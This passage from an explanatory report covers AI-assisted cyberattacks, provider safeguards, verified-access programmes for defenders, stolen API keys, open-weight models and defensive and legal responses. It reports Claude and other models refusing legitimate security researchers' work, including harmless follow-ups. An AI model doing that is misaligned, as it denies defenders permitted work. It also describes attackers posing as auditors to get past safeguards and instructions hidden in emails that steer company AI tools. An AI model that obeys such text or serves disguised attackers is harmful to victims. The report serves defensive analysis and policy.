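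Banning an attacker's account doesn't remove the attacker from a victim's network, so victims need a warning. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic contacted victims, government authorities and other companies. Google says it works with law enforcement when appropriate and uses what it learns to improve its classifiers and models.

Companies have also acted against the same attackers. Vehent recalls that in February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disabled accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups. Microsoft and Google also investigate break-ins for customers, so they can find attacks that didn't use their own models. In one case, Google discovered that criminals planned to use a zero-day in a mass attack. Google had high confidence that the criminals had developed the attack with AI, but did not think they had used Gemini. Google told the software's maker, and this warning may have prevented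 the attack.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A penetration tester who writes an attack on a software flaw to prove to a client that it is dangerous may need exactly the same code as a criminal. Specialists call such work dual-use, and it's often impossible to tell from the wording of a request whether the person has permission to test the system. Attackers exploit this by posing as defenders, as the 2025 spying group did. Google found another group presenting its search for router flaws as a security audit.

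Attackers are also rare among the people who ask for this kind of help. Suppose that 100,000 people use a model for security work and 100 of them are attackers. A detector that flags 95% of the attackers and only 1% of everyone else would flag 95 attackers and 999 innocent people. The share of flagged users who were attackers would be:

95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

A company that banned everyone the detector flagged would mostly ban legitimate customers. If it had verified 80% of its legitimate users and checked them separately, the detector would flag only about 200 of the remaining legitimate users, and the share of attackers among flagged users would rise to 32%. These figures are invented, but they show that verifying defenders can also make attackers easier to find.

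Anthropic and OpenAI both use this approach. In July 2026, Anthropic blocked dual-use work by default and let verified defenders apply for an exception. Ordinary tasks, such as reviewing one's own code or installing a fix for a known flaw, don't need approval. Even for verified users, Anthropic forbids activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, and OpenAI forbids data theft and unauthorised testing.

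### How verified access works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing attacks on flaws | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
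| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm has to prove that it does this work professionally, for example with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

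Some genuine security firms may still not qualify. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, and says Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

Verified users are blocked less often, but Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to the identity checks that banks must make before opening an account. The comparison fits the identity check well, but knowing who someone is doesn't establish that they have permission to attack a particular network. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the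 systems approves each test in advance, but it would find that approval much harder to check than a person's identity.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the separate filters, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four combinations of model and access completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing an attack that uses several flaws.

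| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so the model itself must have been refusing almost all of these requests. Daybreak Blue is therefore mainly useful for less sensitive work. The test also shows how much an attacker would gain by taking over a Daybreak Red account. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

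Specialist access now gives approved users a more capable model as well as one that refuses less. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. A mistaken approval could therefore do more harm. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI has started with a small number of customers because of this risk. OpenAI has also added identity checks, and the model checks in with the company more often when someone asks for high-risk work.

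Some defenders distrust the monitoring. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Members were angry because they thought OpenAI might use their work to train models that competed with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, later told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

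OpenAI is also planning a system that would check for misuse while the data stays on a customer's own infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, OpenAI would receive a signal about the type of activity the system found. This would protect customers' privacy better, but a short signal would give an investigator less information than the full conversation.

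### Who gets refused and who gets through

Legitimate users have complained about refusals throughout 2026. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude was blocking security researchers and could reject even harmless messages. If it had blocked something earlier in a conversation, it might also reject a simple follow-up, and the researcher would have to start again. By August, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

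Anthropic warns that Claude may block permitted work even for approved users, and says that high demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access past the two-week target. OpenAI expects its automatic checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but that could still be a large portion of the traffic from security researchers, who make up a small share of all users. Neither company gives an error rate with these statements.

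OpenAI's completion test is the best available measurement, but it can't show how many refusals were mistakes. One sample request was for a tool to get around a Mac's password protection and decrypt the browser's cookies. Either a security tester or a thief might need such a tool, and many people would want an ordinary chatbot to refuse.

Evidence about missed attackers comes mostly from cases that providers eventually caught. Anthropic stopped every operation in its September 2026 report, but often after serious harm. GTG-50029 had already broken into a third of its known targets, and ShinyHunters affiliates had reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. When an attacker can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, a ban that follows days of investigation does more to protect later victims than the current one. Automatic suspension is faster,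 but it makes mistakes that human review is meant to catch.

### When the account belongs to someone else

Identity checks help less if an attacker uses someone else's access. Businesses usually connect their software to a model with an access key, a long code that works like a password. An attacker who steals a key can sell it, use the model for free and pass as its owner, which Anthropic calls "loot", "compute" and "cover".

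The hacktivist GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month. The requests reached Anthropic under the names of legitimate customers, so the registration details pointed to the wrong people. Closing such an account would also punish a victim, who might depend on it for a product or service. Anthropic eventually discovered the campaign, but the stolen access lasted long enough for the attacker to take an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of database files, including information about political donors.

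A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks and attacked other organisations with it, including a French retail chain. Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems and that the attackers did not compromise Anthropic's own systems.

Criminals also sell stolen keys to brokers, who supply unofficial resellers offering cheap access to well-known models. Some resellers cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised discounted Claude access but secretly connected buyers to a different model. It also stole buyers' Anthropic account details and sold them to other resellers, so a customer's account could end up hiding an attacker's identity.

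State-linked groups also use shared access. Google found that a Chinese group that had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia was using software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Pooling can hide one person's pattern of requests among other people's, and it makes losing a single account less disruptive. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces of these pooling services instead of judging each account alone.

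Providers can also make stolen keys less useful by limiting how long they last. Under its verification programme, Anthropic requires verified organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept ordinary keys for Defense Access. An attacker could not run a month-long campaign on one seven-day key, but could keep looking for new ones. Anthropic advises all its customers to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their most important systems.

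### Models with no provider to watch them

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no account for an AI company to close. Vehent argues that the successful takedowns of 2024 and 2025 relied on "a control that only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer". Google has seen a China-linked group run open-weight models inside cloud systems the group had broken into. The victim supplied the computing power for the attack, and might have been the only one besides the attacker who could see the model's instructions.

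Companies can sometimes monitor the use of open-weight models too, because large models need expensive hardware and many people pay a hosting company to run them. In June 2025, Google identified malware from APT28, a Russian state group, that got its commands from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, which could in principle have detected and blocked the requests. A company may also have been hosting the DeepSeek model that an ARTEX operator used. If so, that company had an opportunity to act, although it may have had little ability or incentive to do so.

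### Do provider controls still matter?

Vehent is plainly right that account takedowns "no longer work as a control" against attackers who run open-weight models on their own infrastructure. The broader claim that provider controls no longer matter at all is true only if attackers lose nothing by giving up the models that providers can monitor.

The ARTEX campaigns show that many attackers lose little by using DeepSeek's models. The campaigns ran largely on those models, and some of the attackers broke into major organisations. If the FBI is right that a lack of visible safeguards was part of DeepSeek's appeal, other companies' safeguards influenced the attackers' choice. But DeepSeek was also much cheaper, so many of them might have chosen it anyway.

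By contrast, none of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

The absence of known cases is not strong evidence by itself, because an attacker skilled enough to get past Mythos's safeguards might also avoid notice. Attackers also had less time to try these models. The report covers activity from December 2025, but AISI did not publish its first results for Mythos Preview until April 2026.

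A failed attempt to get one of Anthropic's unreleased models provides better evidence. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen data from hotel-booking and financial companies, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a pre-release version of Claude, and all of them failed. The attacker already had stolen keys for other models, so the effort suggests that at least one attacker valued better models highly. The failure also shows that restricting access can work even against someone who is good at stealing it.

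According to the September report, GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 both ran espionage operations with Claude, and GTG-10007 used it to look for zero-days. For much of 2026, even capable spies evidently thought a hosted model was worth the risk of being watched. This contradicts a common argument against blocking security researchers. Tim Becker, quoted by PiunikaWeb, says that real attackers rely on models they host themselves. Some do, and Becker is right that blocking Claude would not stop an attacker who has a good enough alternative.

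Whether an attacker can do without a provider's model depends on the target. A cheap open-weight model may be enough to exploit an old flaw in an unmaintained website. But on AISI's simulated company network, open-weight models didn't finish an attack that the strongest closed models could. Attackers therefore still have a reason to use a provider-controlled model against a well-defended network.

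That advantage is temporary, because open-weight models keep improving. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present "a defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. The window may last only months, judging by the gap AISI measured between open-weight and closed models.

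## What can defenders and governments do?

If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, organisations can't count on AI companies to keep attackers away. They have to protect their own networks, mostly with measures that already exist. CISA thinks companies need the same protections as before, but that agent frameworks have made them more urgent (Geller, 2026, *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*). Governments have issued plenty of warnings and advice. They could learn much more about attackers if they also required victims to report what they know about the attackers' use of AI.

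### Records an intruder can't alter

A computer normally keeps its logs on its own disk, so an intruder who takes full control of it can delete or change them. CISA therefore advises organisations to copy logs to a separate central system that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. The accounts that run the organisation's network shouldn't also control this system, or an intruder who steals an administrator's password could alter both copies of the logs.

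A company has to copy its logs promptly, because a three-hour attack can begin and end between nightly copies. If the company sends copies every few seconds, an intruder can still stop new ones but can't take back those already sent. A sudden stop is also suspicious, and CISA tells defenders to watch for security tools that have stopped working.

Organisations also need to keep the copies long enough. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide to responding faster, recommends storing sign-in and administrative records for at least 90 days. When the FBI issued its alert on 5 December, an organisation with 90 days of records could search back to 6 September. That covers the campaigns that the alert dates from October, but not the first known misuse of ARTEX in August. A patient spy may go unnoticed for longer than 90 days.

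Many accounts belong to software instead of people, such as a backup program with its own credentials for a company's cloud service. The FBI warns that attackers take over such accounts because their activity blends into normal business. This happened when agents entered ConnectWise customers' systems as a trusted application. To investigate, a customer needs to know who gave the application its permissions, when someone added new credentials to it, and what data it read. Vehent recommends listing every automated account and giving high priority to alerts about new credentials and permissions.

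A company's own AI tools need similar records. Attackers can hide instructions in the emails or invoices these tools read. If the log shows only that a tool changed a payment, investigators can't tell whether an employee asked for the change or an outsider's email caused it. They also need the instructions the tool received and the documents it had read. The FBI advises against letting a system that reads untrusted material make payments or alter records without a person's approval.

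Staff can destroy evidence while cleaning up after an attack. Reinstalling a compromised machine removes the intruder's programs, but also wipes the memory and disk that might show what they did. CISA advises teams to practise copying both so that they can do it quickly in an emergency.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions it needs. A thief who steals a loan agent's password should then see only that agent's customers. The FBI also wants organisations to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that work only for a specific task. This could have protected the Greek government body whose mailboxes VAPOR PANDA read using keys from 2022.

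The South Korean firms lacked an even more basic control. Some of their services returned a customer's record to anyone who supplied the right identifier. Vehent recommends that the server check who is making each sensitive request and whether they are entitled to that record. Agents then couldn't get other people's data this way, however many well-formed requests they sent.

CISA also recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, such as a hardware key that responds only to the genuine website, so a fake sign-in page collects nothing the attacker can reuse. It protects less well against attacks on automated accounts, which have nobody to press the key, or against an attacker who takes over a session after the real user has signed in.

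Patching promptly closes known flaws, but the FBI guide cites one security firm's finding that attackers begin scanning for a flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement. They still have to break in after scanning, but very few organisations can update everything in 15 minutes, so they have to choose what to fix first. Because AI agents can quickly link several small weaknesses, the FBI recommends starting with flaws that lie on a path to critical systems rather than fixing flaws in order of severity. A minor flaw in a forgotten supplier portal may therefore be more urgent than a severe one on an isolated machine.

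Suppliers are harder to control. ConnectWise's customers couldn't stop someone from stealing ConnectWise's credentials, but they can limit what a supplier's software is allowed to do in their systems. A backup service has to read mail and files, but it may not need to change administrators' permissions. The FBI guide suggests asking suppliers in advance what they block automatically, what they only report and which systems they don't cover. The guide also says the ConnectWise attackers "attempted to sign in" to more than 2,250 customer environments, a more cautious description than the one in the FBI's November alert. Each customer needs its own records to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

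### Combining weak signals

Conventional alarms often respond to a single event that is rarely innocent, such as the arrival of a known malicious file. The Korean thefts contained no such event, so Vehent recommends combining weaker signs. A bank could check how many customers' records a session opened, whether the identifiers changed in a regular pattern, whether sensitive data came back in bulk, and whether identical requests came from other addresses.

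This suits attacks made of ordinary-looking requests because an attacker can disguise one request much more easily than the whole theft. Someone who wants 10,000 customers' records has to retrieve all 10,000, however normal each request looks.

The cost is false alarms. Take the earlier invented bank, with a million ordinary sessions a day and four independent signs that each appear in 5% of them. If each sign also appears in 80% of malicious sessions, the bank has these options:

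| Signs needed to raise an alarm | Malicious sessions caught | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | 97% | About 14,000 |
| At least three | 82% | About 480 |
| All four | 41% | About 6 |

Requiring three of the four signs instead of all four catches twice as many malicious sessions but produces 77 times as many false alarms. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, the daily work rises from about an hour to about 80 hours, or ten people working eight-hour shifts.

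The strict rule may be enough to catch a thief who needs many sessions. If ten malicious sessions each had an independent 41% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be over 99%. But the sessions would resemble each other, so a rule that missed one might miss them all. A bank would also need to measure its own rates first, because an auditor who looks up hundreds of accounts could show several signs at once.

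### Four hours or ten minutes

The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (administrator-level control) in under three hours. Suppose two organisations with the same alarms each face an attacker who takes three hours to gain privileged access. At one, staff review alerts four hours after they arrive. The other automatically isolates the affected account within ten minutes. The times below run from the start of the attack.

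| First alert | Staff review it | Automatic isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 2 hours 55 minutes | 6 hours 55 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes |

The organisation that waits four hours is too late even if the alert comes the moment the attack begins. Automatic isolation is in time if the alert comes within the first 2 hours and 50 minutes. It doesn't help if there is no alert, or if the attacker has a second account that nobody has noticed.

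The three-hour figure describes Storm-0940's pace in several cases, not an average. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, points out that the FBI repeated the figure when launching a 90-day campaign called Countershift but didn't say how common that pace was. The FBI guide also cites a security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. So a four-hour delay was already too long for many intrusions before ARTEX existed.

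Defenders who isolate an account also have to make sure the attacker loses access. Blocking new sign-ins may leave an existing session open, according to the guide, which recommends testing this with a practice account. Defenders also have to remove any credentials the attacker has added.

Automatic action can cause harm. Isolating the account that runs a payment system could stop customers from paying their bills, and abruptly shutting down industrial equipment can be more dangerous than letting it run in a restricted mode. When Storm-0940 tried to guess passwords, automatic lockouts made nearly all the guesses useless, but they probably also kept some owners of the 327 accounts from working.

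The FBI suggests starting with narrow actions that staff can easily reverse. It also suggests that a named person decide whether to take an essential service offline, based on conditions that person wrote down in advance. The bank in the earlier example could act automatically when all four signs appear, which would interrupt about six innocent sessions a day. Acting on any three signs would interrupt about 480, so staff should probably check those alarms before the bank acts.

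### AI on the defenders' side

Cisco Talos thinks AI could make defenders faster too. There is better evidence that AI can find and repair flaws than that it can stop an attack in progress.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' automated systems searched widely used software for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). Models have improved a lot since, so these figures probably understate what AI can now do. But nobody was attacking the software during the contest, and no business was relying on it while the systems changed it.

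In *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers do. He cites a saying that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another target, but a defender whose agent does the same has caused an outage that somebody in the organisation has to answer for. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

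Britain is planning a national system of defensive agents. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* says the system would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that some agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks, possibly without a person involved. Each organisation would control its own agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable and explainable AI among the requirements. This requirement may be the hardest to meet, because Claude gave the 2025 spying group many false findings, and a defensive agent that made similar mistakes could shut down healthy systems.

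The UK government is also testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, through a centre described in its paper *When AI Leaves the Lab*. These trials could provide more relevant evidence than DARPA's contest if the government records how many real intrusions the models catch and how many false alarms they raise.

Defenders will also depend on the companies that make the best models. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that access to these models will become part of basic security, and that Britain needs to avoid long-term dependence on their makers. Security researchers already had a version of this problem in 2026, when Claude refused some of their legitimate requests.

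### Would good practice have stopped the attacks?

In November, the NCSC wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen from agent frameworks. Most of the public cases support this. Checking whether each user was allowed to access a record would have closed the holes in the Korean services, replacing old keys would have protected the Greek mailboxes, and installing updates promptly would have protected websites from exploit_agent. Ordinary lockouts stopped most of Storm-0940's password guessing.

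Better practice could have prevented the ConnectWise attack or reduced the damage, but a customer that did many things right could still have been at risk from its supplier's stolen credentials. Good practice also can't guarantee protection against an unknown flaw. Attackers using the CAIRN framework allegedly found one while breaking into Asian universities, and the French-speaking hacktivist used another against WordPress sites. Their victims had no update to install, although limited permissions and separate networks might have contained the intruders.

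Even simple measures are difficult to apply everywhere. Suppose that a company has 1,000 systems and secures 99% of them, which leaves 10 weak ones. A human attacker who has time to check 50 systems at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

An agent that checks all 1,000 can find all 10. The company's security hasn't changed, but attackers are now much more likely to exploit its mistakes. Even the big Korean banks, which spent heavily on security, had weak systems of this kind. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to attackers who use AI, so the agency evidently doesn't think good practice is widespread.

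The NCSC's claim also covers only the attacks it had seen, which probably under-represent quiet ones, and it doesn't predict how stronger models will perform. A week later, after OpenAI's models had taken over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours. Zero Energy had neither the latest updates nor a security team, so the takeover can't show that good practice fails against the best models, but it does show that an organisation needs more than strong barriers.

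### Warnings, directives and advice

The FBI issued its first detailed alert on ARTEX on 13 November, about three months after the first known misuse. CISA's alert followed on 30 November, the day the FBI launched Countershift. Most of this advice is voluntary, but federal civilian agencies must follow CISA's binding directives. One of these, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, sets out how to prioritise security updates by risk. CISA also scans the internet-facing systems of American government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations for free, which helps those that don't have a complete list of their own systems.

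Alerts can help victims find past intrusions. The FBI's December notice lists about 100 internet addresses connected with attacks, and an organisation can search its stored logs for them. But the FBI warns that an address an attacker once used may now belong to someone innocent, and advises checking before blocking it. The short life of many ARTEX consoles suggests that such lists also go out of date quickly.

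The FBI also depends on victims to report attacks. Brett Leatherman, who leads its Cyber Division, says early reports let the bureau warn others and pursue the people responsible. He has separately complained that companies share too little and misunderstand what the FBI does with their data.

### Which laws would improve the evidence

Mandatory reporting reduces this dependence on volunteers. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, set out similar 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines and extended regulation to companies that manage other organisations' IT. In the United States, a 2022 law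 called CIRCIA provides for critical infrastructure operators to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress left the details to CISA, which proposed rules in 2024.

These laws weren't designed to count AI-directed attacks. NIS2 requires the final report to give the likely type of threat or root cause, but doesn't specifically require the victim to say whether an AI agent took part. Japan's data leak reports have a similar gap.

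Adding a few standard questions to the final incident report would probably improve public evidence more than any other measure here. Victims could say whether they found signs of an AI agent, what those signs were, whether the attack succeeded and how long it took them to notice. Many would have to answer "unknown", because the best evidence is often on the attacker's server. Even so, regulators could publish totals that separate attempts from break-ins and suspected AI use from confirmed use. The questions would not suit the 24-hour warning, because few victims would know the answers by then.

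Reports from AI companies could also show how attackers use AI. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code lists cyberattacks among the risks to assess. The duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold, but developers can't report attacks they can't see, such as those that use downloaded copies.

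California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law treats a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a potential catastrophe only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most known AI-directed attacks fall well below those thresholds, so the law is unlikely to produce a useful record of ordinary misuse. In Britain, AISI's published tests provide good evidence of what models can do, but little about who is misusing them.

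Prosecutions are rarer but can reveal much more about each attacker, because investigators can seize devices and a defendant can challenge the evidence. They usually require the suspect to be in a country that will hand them over. Italy, for example, extradited a Kazakh ransomware suspect in November 2026. Sanctions can reach people and companies that a court can't. In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company it linked to a Chinese state hacking group, which barred Americans from doing business with the company. Sanctions don't require a trial, and a government can impose them while keeping its best evidence secret.
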